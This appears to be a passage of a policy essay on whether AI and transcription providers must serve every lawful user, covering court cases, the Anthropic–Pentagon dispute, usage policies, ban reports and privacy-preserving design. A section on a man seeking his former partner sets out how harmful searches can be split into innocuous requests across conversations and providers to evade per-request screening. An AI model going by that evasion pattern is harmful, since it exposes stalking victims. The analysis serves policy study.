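The Supreme Court has twice in recent years refused to make companies pay for serving wrongdoers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a victim's relatives sued social media companies after a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Eve. The statute they sued under covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The companies knew in general that the Islamic State used their platforms, but the relatives did not allege that the gunman had used them to plan the attack. The Court compared the companies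 to phone and email providers, which people do not normally regard as accomplices to crimes arranged through their services.

The Court found that companies have no general duty to cut off customers after discovering that they use the service for illegal purposes. It also treated the platforms' recommendation algorithms as part of their infrastructure, because they matched any content with any user likely to want it. But it allowed that the result could differ if a company provided routine services in an unusual way or sold something especially dangerous, citing the morphine case as an example.

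In the second case, *Cox v. Sony*, the company knew more. Cox sells internet access to millions of households. Music companies sent it more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who appeared to be pirating songs. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the music companies argued that Cox kept repeat infringers for the subscription revenue while it disconnected customers who didn't pay their bills. A jury awarded them $1 billion.

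On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. Continuing to serve known infringers is not enough, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. The copyright owner must show that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, argued that other forms of secondary liability should remain available, as AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports.

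*Cox* helps the case for serving everyone more than *Taamneh* does, because the company had warnings about particular accounts and could easily have closed them. But each notice identified only an internet connection, which a whole family might share, and disconnecting it would have cut them all off over copyright infringement. A warning that a particular user is hunting for a particular woman identifies the person and concerns a much more serious harm. *Cox* is also a ruling on copyright law alone, so, like *Taamneh*, it doesn't affect the reasoning about information brokers in *Remsburg*.

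Knobbe Martens, another law firm, sees potential implications of Cox for generative AI services. A transcription company has a fairly good argument for relying on Cox, since people transcribe many kinds of things, almost all of them lawful. Building a customised system for one customer wouldn't by itself defeat that argument, because the test is whether the provider tailored the service to the wrongdoing rather than to the customer. The provider of an assistant that writes the offending text is in a weaker position, because Cox was about liability for what subscribers did, and a claimant could say that the provider's own model did part of the wrong.

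Neither decision gave anyone a right to an account. Twitter was free to ban terrorists and Cox to disconnect pirates. The Supreme Court decided only that the companies did not owe damages under those laws for failing to do so.

### Neutral infrastructure

Network companies and civil liberties groups have long made the related argument that companies running some of the internet's most basic services should not choose among lawful users at all. EFF argued in 2022 that these companies usually can't remove a single post, so they take down the whole site, and that they know little about the people they cut off. Once a company has shown that it will cut people off, governments and angry crowds will ask it to cut off others, often people with less power.

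Cloudflare, which shields websites from attacks, has tried to stay neutral about whom it serves. After it dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told staff that nobody should have the power he had just used. In August 2022 the company compared its security services to those of a phone company, which doesn't disconnect subscribers for saying awful things. Three days later it made an exception and blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users harassed people and published their home addresses. Prince said there was an immediate threat to human life.

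I think EFF's praise for Microsoft's decision on Unit 8200 is consistent with all this. EFF was worried about companies policing what people publish, while Microsoft ended services that an army was using to store and search other people's private calls.

An AI assistant is harder to class as infrastructure in this sense than a phone company or a transcription service. A phone company carries the caller's words without changing or adding to them. A transcription service produces a new text, but it does roughly the same thing to every recording. An assistant composes its answer. If it reads transcripts of a hundred hours of calls and replies that a woman has probably moved to a certain street, the provider's model produced that conclusion. The Court's description of Twitter's algorithms doesn't fit an assistant well. At the hearing in a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch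 suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the law that shields platforms from liability for other people's content, although the Court never ruled on the point.

The complaint that providers have only blunt tools is also weaker for assistants. Cloudflare can protect a website or not, but an assistant can decline one question and answer the next. But as more people depend on assistants for ordinary work, losing access becomes more like losing phone service, and wrongful refusals do more harm. Providers therefore have good reason to be reluctant to close accounts, though less reason to answer every lawful question.

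### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The biggest fight so far over whether a provider must allow every lawful use has been between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out most of the facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for this work, and by January 2026 its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting AI select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the department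 typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these two limits.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given what a mistake could do. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

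Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, cutting it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

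Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the official who had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security in a memo, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

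The government's argument is better than that email makes it look. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Unlike Amodei, the president and the members of Congress who write the laws on surveillance and war are elected. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer. "Mass surveillance" also has no agreed definition, so officers would have to guess how the company defined it.

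Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the department faces real uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful military uses.

These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but it is less clear that they are reasons to label the company a security risk. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer made this point in court, arguing that the government could just not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs.

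### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures later that month and ruled them illegal on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond first. One of the statutes defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do so. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the department could test each new model before using it. A fear of sabotage was also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to declare Claude essential to national security and with the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about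 its newer model, Mythos.

In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the history of the case. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department of War reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority also thought Anthropic was designated because it refused contract terms, not because of its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation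 Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Katsas worries about what Anthropic might do before it hands a model over, so the fact that Anthropic can't reach installed models only partly answers his concern. Every AI company shapes how its models behave, and an army can't inspect any of those models the way it inspects a rifle. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was technically no riskier than other models of its kind, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the department leave, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do.

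The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling against the wider ban still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

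Neither court held that providers must allow every lawful use, and Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose its suppliers. But the dispute has made it expensive for a provider to set limits, and a smaller company would probably have accepted the department's terms. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation.

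### When the lawful user is the state

Leaving everything to the law is a problem because lawful conduct can still expose people to harm. In most American states, people may record their own calls without telling the other person. So a man could lawfully record a call with his former partner and lawfully ask an assistant where she might be living. The police may have no reason to act until he goes there. A provider that had to wait for a court could not turn him away until something had happened to her.

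The problem is worse when the user is a government. If an ordinary user is wrong about what the law allows, a prosecutor or judge can correct them. A government's own lawyers usually give the first answer about its surveillance, often in secret, and the people under surveillance can't challenge a programme they have never heard of. Governments can also change the law, as the Department of Justice's shifting rules on reporters' records illustrate. Some governments persecute people legally, and a provider that served every user who obeyed local law would have no grounds to refuse a Chinese security agency that wanted to transcribe the calls of Uyghurs.

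Even in a democracy, the law may depend on practical limits to surveillance that AI removes. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. But American agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. When analysts had to read such data themselves, they could examine only a limited number of people closely, whereas a model can go through everyone's data. Anthropic has reasonably said that surveillance law was not written with this capability in mind.

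Defenders of serving every lawful user would reply that Congress should then change the law. They don't want a few executives to decide which surveillance a country may conduct, and they can fairly add that a company which blocks a bad programme today may block a good one tomorrow. This is a strong argument against letting companies make rules for everybody, but Anthropic was setting terms for its own product, and the department could and did turn to other companies. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other systems. Congress also remains free to overrule such terms by passing a law after public debate. In the meantime, the person on the recording is not obviously better off if the government alone decides which surveillance to allow.

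Anthropic's surveillance limit was rather narrow. It protected Americans, and its terms expressly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so it would have given little protection to an activist living abroad. It also limited what the department could do with Claude, but Anthropic had never tried to turn the department away.

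## The case for banning uses, not users

In its dispute with the Department of War, Anthropic insisted on two limits that remained from the rules it applies to everyone. Some people think all providers should rely mainly on such rules. In their view, a provider should ban harmful activities for all users, refuse requests that break the rules, and close an account only for what its owner has done with it, not because the owner is a soldier, a private detective or a Russian.

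A provider that bans uses can forbid things the law allows, such as searching for a former partner's new address. It judges the request first and the person later, if at all. This has some advantages. Users can read the rules in advance. A stalker can easily call himself a reporter, so his request is usually better evidence than his stated job. And if the provider misjudges a request, a harmless user loses one answer but keeps the account.

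### What Anthropic and OpenAI forbid

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 comes close to stating this position. Anthropic writes that the policy concerns how people use its products and does not categorically exclude any industry or line of business. So a detective agency may use Claude, but not to follow people.

The policy forbids users to target or track anyone without consent by monitoring their location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations. The ban includes analyzing data collected earlier, such as old recordings. Users may not build tools for such surveillance, or have Claude suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest. They may not compile dossiers on people, or identify or locate them from anonymous activity, in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. A separate section on privacy bars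 them from collecting private contact details, health data or biometric data without permission.

Some of these rules depend on the user's purpose. Compiling a dossier breaks the rule only if the user means to do something bad with it, which Anthropic usually can't know. The tracking rule is easier to apply because it doesn't mention purpose, but read literally it would prohibit a lot of journalism, since reporters often study the movements and contacts of people who would rather they didn't. Anthropic therefore adds that the surveillance section does not prohibit journalism, provided nobody uses it for the forbidden purposes. This exception is somewhat circular. A reporter who works through a minister's leaked travel records is both doing journalism and tracking someone, and Anthropic would have to decide which of the two to treat it as.

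Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the new list of high-risk uses omits automatically generating and publishing content, which under the 2025 version required human review and a notice that AI was involved. This is the policy's most visible change for the news business, and it matters to publishers, but it makes no difference to a source like Mustafa Aksu. Nothing in the policy would obviously stop a reporter like Phelim Kine from pasting in an interview that his source had freely given.

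If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, or slow down, limit, suspend or end their access. Rijo points out that the previous version said "learn" instead of "suspect", and that the warning and the limit are new. The milder sanctions fit the position well, since a provider can respond to a first bad request without closing the account. Acting on suspicion fits less well, because a suspected user may not have done anything. Bans are still common, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025.

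OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover surveillance more briefly. Users may not monitor or profile people, or gather and spread their private information, without authorisation. They may not build facial recognition databases without consent. Users can appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced the policy wrongly. OpenAI's *Business terms* also forbid customers to use the service in ways that violate a third party's rights.

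When the user works for the state, OpenAI and Anthropic may judge the user as well as the use. OpenAI must approve national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses in advance. The October 2025 version of its *Usage policies* required approval only for national security and intelligence, and law enforcement has since been added. When OpenAI considers an exception, it looks at the partner as well as the proposed use and the safeguards. Anthropic can also tailor its restrictions for particular government customers. Two police forces could therefore propose the same use and get different answers. This is probably unavoidable, because a tool that is safe with one police force may not be safe with another.

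### Deciding on a single request

An assistant has to apply such rules within seconds, usually without knowing who is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document explaining how their models should do this.

Anthropic's constitution describes the values and judgment the company wants Claude to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic accepts that Claude typically can't verify whom it is talking to, so it asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given context and pick the response that would be best across all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It can help with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. Claude should weigh factors including how likely and how severe the harm is, how much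 its help adds to what is freely available, and whether the people at risk have agreed to the risk, which third parties generally haven't.

If a thousand people ask how to find out who owns a house, nearly all of them want to buy it or have a problem with a fence. A few may want to frighten the owner, but in many places they could get the answer from a public register, so refusing would annoy hundreds of people and hardly slow those few down. If a thousand people each upload calls they recorded secretly and ask where the woman on them lives, a much larger share will be dangerous, and most couldn't easily get the answer elsewhere. The worst outcome is a killing like that of Amy Boyer, whose stalker bought her work address from Docusearch.

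What the user says can also change the decision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude should explain how to reset an online bank password, but not to someone who says they want to steal money from their grandmother's account.

OpenAI's Model Spec leads to similar results, with more emphasis on the type of information. The first version, published in 2024, told models not to give out private or sensitive information about people even if it was somewhere online. A model could provide a public official's office number but not their personal one. The Model Spec also discussed a user who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to prevent theft. The model should give this user the benefit of the doubt, and OpenAI can act against the account if the user turns out to be a thief. The 2025 versions added that a model should refuse even help it would normally give once a user implies that they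 intend harm.

Both companies expect their models to answer some people who are lying. They accept this because a model strict enough to stop every liar would be useless to everyone else, and because they can still ban accounts afterward.

### The man looking for his former partner

A man who wants to find a former partner doesn't have to ask for her address. He could ask for help in smaller steps.

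| Request | Who else might send it |
|---|---|
| Transcribe these twelve phone calls | A reporter or a podcast editor |
| List every place and employer the woman mentions | An oral historian |
| Suggest which part of the city fits these details | Somebody planning a move |
| Write a friendly message asking her sister how she is | A relative who has lost touch |

An assistant that saw only one of these requests would have little reason to refuse it. Together, they look like the man's search for someone who moved without telling him where. Few oral historians want to find out which part of the city their subject lives in and then write to her sister. The assistant also helps him more at each step, because combining scattered remarks into a location is the part he would find hardest to do himself.

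The recordings may contain further evidence. If the woman says on one of them that she doesn't want him to know where she lives, an assistant with the transcript has enough information to refuse. Transcription software processes the same sentence only to turn it into text.

He might still be a father who has to deliver custody papers. A use restriction handles this fairly well, because the assistant doesn't need to find out whether he is telling the truth. It can refuse to locate her for anyone and suggest that he go through a lawyer or the court, which delays an honest father somewhat. The rule is harder on a woman who wants to know whether a violent former partner has moved close to her. She would get the same refusal, and the police may be slow to tell her anything.

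The man can get around a rule like this by spreading his requests over several conversations or companies. A transcription service would see only the first request, and an assistant might see only the third and be unable to judge it alongside the others. Organised groups already work this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that people running scams and influence operations may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

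### Users banned for surveillance

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on accounts they have banned. Several of the cases concern users who were watching other people.

In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably from China, whose users were promoting a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that it sent Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West. They used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the tool and help debug its code, though the tool seems to have run on other companies' models. They also used it to translate and analyse screenshots, some of which showed announcements of protests for Uyghur rights.

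OpenAI's October 2025 report described a user who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model was meant to compare travel bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people of interest were travelling. Other users wanted to know who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. OpenAI said its models gave them only publicly available information, and it banned these accounts too.

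In another case from the February 2026 report, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same person also had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The status reports described an effort to silence critics in China and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Its methods included forging documents and impersonating US officials to intimidate people. OpenAI banned the account. It also banned a small group of accounts, probably Chinese, whose users had asked for information about Americans and for advice on face-swapping software. They had also used ChatGPT to draft emails to US state officials and policy analysts, apparently to win the recipients' trust.

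Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a Russian-speaking criminal who gave Claude data that malware had stolen from people's computers. Claude sorted the victims' browsing records and built profiles of them, and Anthropic banned the user. The company drew on later examples when it revised its rules, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) mentions new patterns of surveillance misuse over the previous year.

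The models refused the most blatant request, the plan against the prime minister, but they helped with much of the rest because it was ordinary office work. Editing a status report seems harmless unless one knows what the report is for. If OpenAI had only refused bad requests, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement could have kept using the models to edit reports. A provider that bans uses therefore still has to close some accounts for a pattern of requests, even if each request might be acceptable by itself. Supporters of banning uses can accept this because the pattern is still conduct.

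These reports tend to cover governments and organised criminals. A man looking for one woman would probably not appear in them even if a provider had banned him, so they are weak evidence of how often the same rules protect people like her.

### Admission on conditions

A provider can also require users to agree to specific terms before giving them access. American hospitals and their suppliers have worked this way for years.

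Under the privacy rule of HIPAA, the main US federal health privacy law, a hospital or clinic needs a written contract before an outside company handles identifiable patient records for it. The contract must state what the company may do with the records and forbid it to do anything else with them. The company must protect the records, report any breach, hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions, and return or destroy the records when the contract ends, if feasible. The hospital or clinic must be able to end the contract if the company seriously violates it. The Department of Health and Human Services said in 2016 that the rule applies even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key.

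The department enforces this. In 2016, Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina agreed to pay $750,000 for giving a company the X-rays and other data of about 17,300 patients without a contract. The company was going to digitise the films and keep the silver in them.

Under this rule, a transcription provider can turn down a hospital that won't sign a HIPAA contract, and it doesn't have to decide whether the hospital is dangerous. The contract also covers risks that usage policies mostly ignore, because those policies restrict the user, while the contract mainly restricts the provider to protect patients who never signed anything. A newspaper could ask for a similar contract to protect its sources, in which the provider promises to delete interviews quickly and never train models on them. Such a contract would have protected Aksu more than any rule about what Kine could upload.

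Conditional admission works less well when the user doesn't reveal what the material is. A therapist can upload a session from a personal account, and the provider may never notice. Arizona State University tries to deal with this in the terms for its own transcription tool, *AI Transcript*, which prohibit uploading health information or student records unless the university has cleared them. But the university still depends on users to read and follow the terms.

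### Who has to ask for consent

Transcription companies rely even more on their users to handle consent. Fireflies' *Call Recording Rules* remind users that many places require them to tell people about a recording, and add that "the onus is on you, the user". Granola's *Getting consent* describes a watermark on the user's camera and an automatic message in the chat. Everyone in the meeting can see both, but they appear only when enabled. Michigan Public reported that Otter typically asks the host for permission to record, rather than everyone present.

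Making the user responsible for getting consent is legally understandable, since the user knows who is in the meeting and can ask them. But a man who secretly records his former partner will not ask her, and a busy manager may forget. The person recorded can't do much about it either. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, make the usage policy part of a contract between Anthropic and the user. Other people are not parties to that contract, so they would normally have no right to enforce it.

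The user may not know that the notetaker is there. *An Uninvited Guest*, by a staff member at Carleton College in the US, describes how Otter joined a faculty member's meeting without being invited, and concludes that Otter's default settings "prioritize convenience over consent". Making users responsible for consent does little good if the software starts recording before they have thought about it.

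Guests have begun to sue the providers. The plaintiffs suing Otter say that only the account holder consented, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* describes a December 2025 lawsuit in which a woman named Cruz alleges that Fireflies stores voiceprints of people who never agreed to its terms. Granola also faces a class action, and Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* advises companies to check whether their consent procedures cover people who are not users.

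Otter argued that it acted on behalf of the people in the meeting. The court held instead that it was a third-party eavesdropper, according to Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026). The ruling seems to have come at an early stage, on a motion to dismiss that was due for argument in August, so Otter may still win the case. Other courts have compared such software to the user's own tape recorder. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* describes the split and lists nine states that require everyone's consent to a recording, including California, Florida and Illinois. If more courts treat providers as eavesdroppers, a clause that leaves consent to the user may not protect a provider in those states. ZwillGen's *First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* warns that such clauses can even become liabilities.

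Providers could fix part of this problem by telling everyone, by default, that they are being recorded. That would help guests at a meeting much more than a sentence in the terms of service. It wouldn't help the woman on the secretly recorded calls, because the man could record them on his phone and upload them later.

### Harm that looks like ordinary transcription

Use restrictions work best when harmful requests look different from harmless ones. Nearly all requests to a transcription service look the same, because the user uploads a recording and wants the text. Kine's interview with Aksu and an intercepted call between Aksu and a colleague could both be half an hour of a man talking about Uyghur politics. Neither file would show whether the speakers had agreed to the recording.

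Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance didn't stop Unit 8200, and the company enforced it only after press reports. Still, the rule was useful because Microsoft could disable the unit's services without declaring the whole Ministry of Defense an unfit customer. Its response was fairly close to what people who want to ban uses would recommend, although it came years late.

A provider can also look at how much audio a customer sends. A customer transcribing a million calls an hour is not a reporter, and the provider can ask where the audio comes from without listening to any of it. A man with twelve recordings will not stand out this way. How well providers can spot such users is a separate problem, but a transcription company that can't spot them can rarely enforce its rule.

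### Exclusion by country

Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse to serve some countries, including China. This is a rule about users. A student in Shanghai can't have an account even if she only wants help with her English.

Anthropic's usage policy also forbids users from giving others access in violation of its regional rules, which depend on ownership as well as location. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would exclude companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, even if they operate elsewhere. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) says the 2026 revision clarifies who is excluded on these grounds. Anthropic's promise not to exclude any industry or line of business is consistent with these rules, since it doesn't mention nationality or ownership.

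Anthropic's main argument in 2025 was that governments such as China's can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Even a company with honest managers might then have to break the usage policy, and Anthropic could do little about it from California. This is a reasonable worry about a firm that processes other people's data, and a better reason for exclusion than dislike of the country, but it is a weak reason to exclude the student. The same argument would also exclude a Uyghur in China who wants to translate a letter to a relative abroad, although rules against surveillance ought to protect people like her.

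The exclusion by location also doesn't keep out everyone it is aimed at. The users who sought information about Americans reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A provider could ban accounts like theirs for location or for conduct, but only a ban for conduct fits the principle of banning uses, not users.

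## The case for making the service safer instead

Mustafa Aksu was in danger because Otter had the interview on its servers. The reporter, Phelim Kine, broke no rule when he used Otter, and neither a rule against surveillance nor a ban on users in China would have protected Aksu. This suggests keeping the reporter as a user and removing the danger instead. If storage, training or legal demands put a source at risk, the provider should change how it handles data before it considers excluding anyone.

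The provider is badly placed to judge whether Kine is a real reporter or who Aksu is, and a safer service doesn't require it to, because the same design protects every interview. The design also protects the sources of careless users, who are unlikely to protect them on their own.

Providers can take five main measures. None of them prevents misuse, but between them they reduce the other three routes to exposure.

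| Measure | Routes it closes | What stays open, besides misuse |
|---|---|---|
| On-device transcription | Retention by the provider, demands to the provider, leaks from its servers | Seizure or theft of the user's own machine |
| Deletion after processing | Retention, and later demands and leaks | Anything that happens before deletion |
| No training on content | Part of retention | Demands and leaks |
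| Processing in sealed hardware | Retention, demands and leaks during processing | Copies the user saves elsewhere |
| Notice to everyone recorded | None by itself, but guests can object, leave or say less | All three, once the recording starts |

### Transcription on the user's own machine

With on-device transcription, the user downloads a speech model once, and the phone or laptop then transcribes the audio itself. The provider has no recording to keep, hand over or lose. The police can still seize a reporter's laptop or subpoena the reporter, but the reporter then knows about the demand and can fight it, which the journalists in the LinkedIn case could not do.

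In 2022 OpenAI released the files of its speech model Whisper, which apps such as MacWhisper run on an ordinary Mac. Apple gave app developers a newer on-device model in 2025, designed for long recordings such as lectures and meetings. The French company Mistral released Voxtral Realtime, a model for live transcription, in February 2026. These models are probably good enough for a reporter who only wants an interview typed up, though she should check quotations against the audio.

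Summarising and searching are harder to do locally. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, but the strongest assistants need much bigger computers. A reporter who wants one of the strongest assistants to search two hundred interviews has to send the interviews to someone else's server.

Software on the user's computer doesn't necessarily keep the audio there, either. The notetaker Granola captures sound directly from the computer, but according to its *Security, privacy, and how it all works*, it uses outside companies such as Deepgram and Assembly for transcription, and OpenAI and Anthropic for summaries.

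### Deletion and training

If a provider deletes a recording as soon as the transcript is ready, nobody can demand or steal it later. Granola doesn't store meeting audio, but it keeps transcripts, and business customers can decide for how long. A transcript contains nearly everything that could endanger a source except her voice. Goodwin's *AI Transcription Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns that opposing lawyers and regulators may be able to demand such records.

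A court can also suspend deletion. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The obligation lasted until late September. It didn't affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. A provider that never stores the interview is therefore considerably safer for a source than one that promises to delete it within 30 days.

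A provider that doesn't train on interviews has one less reason to keep them or let staff read them, but a government can still demand whatever the provider stores. Granola trains on anonymised data by default, except for enterprise customers. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) notes that Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that nobody can remove data from a model after training. Users can opt out of future training, but a guest without an account has no setting to change. Anonymising may not help much, because an interview about Uyghur activism in Washington could identify the speaker even without his name.

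### Processing in sealed hardware

Some processors can encrypt part of a server's memory so that even the company running the server can't read it. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. Before the user's device sends a recording, it requests a signed statement of exactly which software the server is running. If the statement matches software the device is set to accept, the device encrypts the recording so that only that software can open it. The software then returns the transcript and keeps no copy.

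Apple has used a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Google announced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, and the Recorder app on its Pixel phones uses it to summarise recordings. Confer, an assistant from Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike, works on the same principle and would have suited Kine.

A provider with such a system can truthfully answer a subpoena by saying it cannot read the recording. But users have to trust the chips. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most hackers but not the provider's staff or a government that can order them to help. Sealed hardware is supposed to keep those people out too.

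### Notice to everyone in the meeting

Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* recommends that providers announce the tool before it records anything, say whether they will train on the recording, and consider letting any participant pause or remove the tool. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) suggests that a provider that depends on guests' consent should get it directly or make the product unusable without it. Otter's rival Read AI already lets anyone in a meeting stop the recording, whether or not they have an account. UC Today's *When the Meeting Ended, Otter Kept Listening* (2026) reports that several American universities have nevertheless banned Read AI from their video calls.

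Even people who know about a notetaker can forget that it is running. UC Today reports that Alex Bilzerian, an engineer, had a Zoom call with some investors in September 2024. Otter emailed him the transcript, along with several hours of what the investors had said after the call, including what he described as "cooked metrics". A notetaker that stopped when the guest left, or that sent nothing automatically, would have prevented this.

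A notetaker that did not share what was said after a participant left a call would sometimes deprive that person of evidence for a legal claim. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist, lost her job on a video call in February 2025. According to Clifford Chance, Fireflies then gave her a transcript of what her colleagues said after she had left, including the hope that her replacement would be a "strapping young man". She is now suing for sex discrimination.

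### Advice to reporters

Press freedom groups already give reporters advice about messages and documents that applies equally well to transcripts. In its *Digital Safety Kit*, the Committee to Protect Journalists tells reporters to find out what data a messaging company keeps and whether governments have obtained it, and to have a routine for deleting messages. The Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains SecureDrop, which lets sources send documents to newsrooms. Reporters open the files on an offline computer or in an isolated, offline part of one.

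A reporter who carefully handles a leaked document but then uploads her interview with the leaker to a cloud transcription service undoes much of that work. She could instead run Whisper on an offline computer. That would be excessive for a city council meeting, where an ordinary cloud service is fine. It makes sense to decide before the interview, because once the app has uploaded the recording, deleting it depends on the provider.

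### The suit against Otter

Meeting guests can't choose the software, but some are trying to change it through the courts. In February 2025, Justin Brewer, a Californian who had never had an Otter account, joined a Zoom meeting where someone else was using Otter. That August he filed *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025) in federal court, seeking to represent everyone in the same position. Three similar suits followed, and the court combined them as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*.

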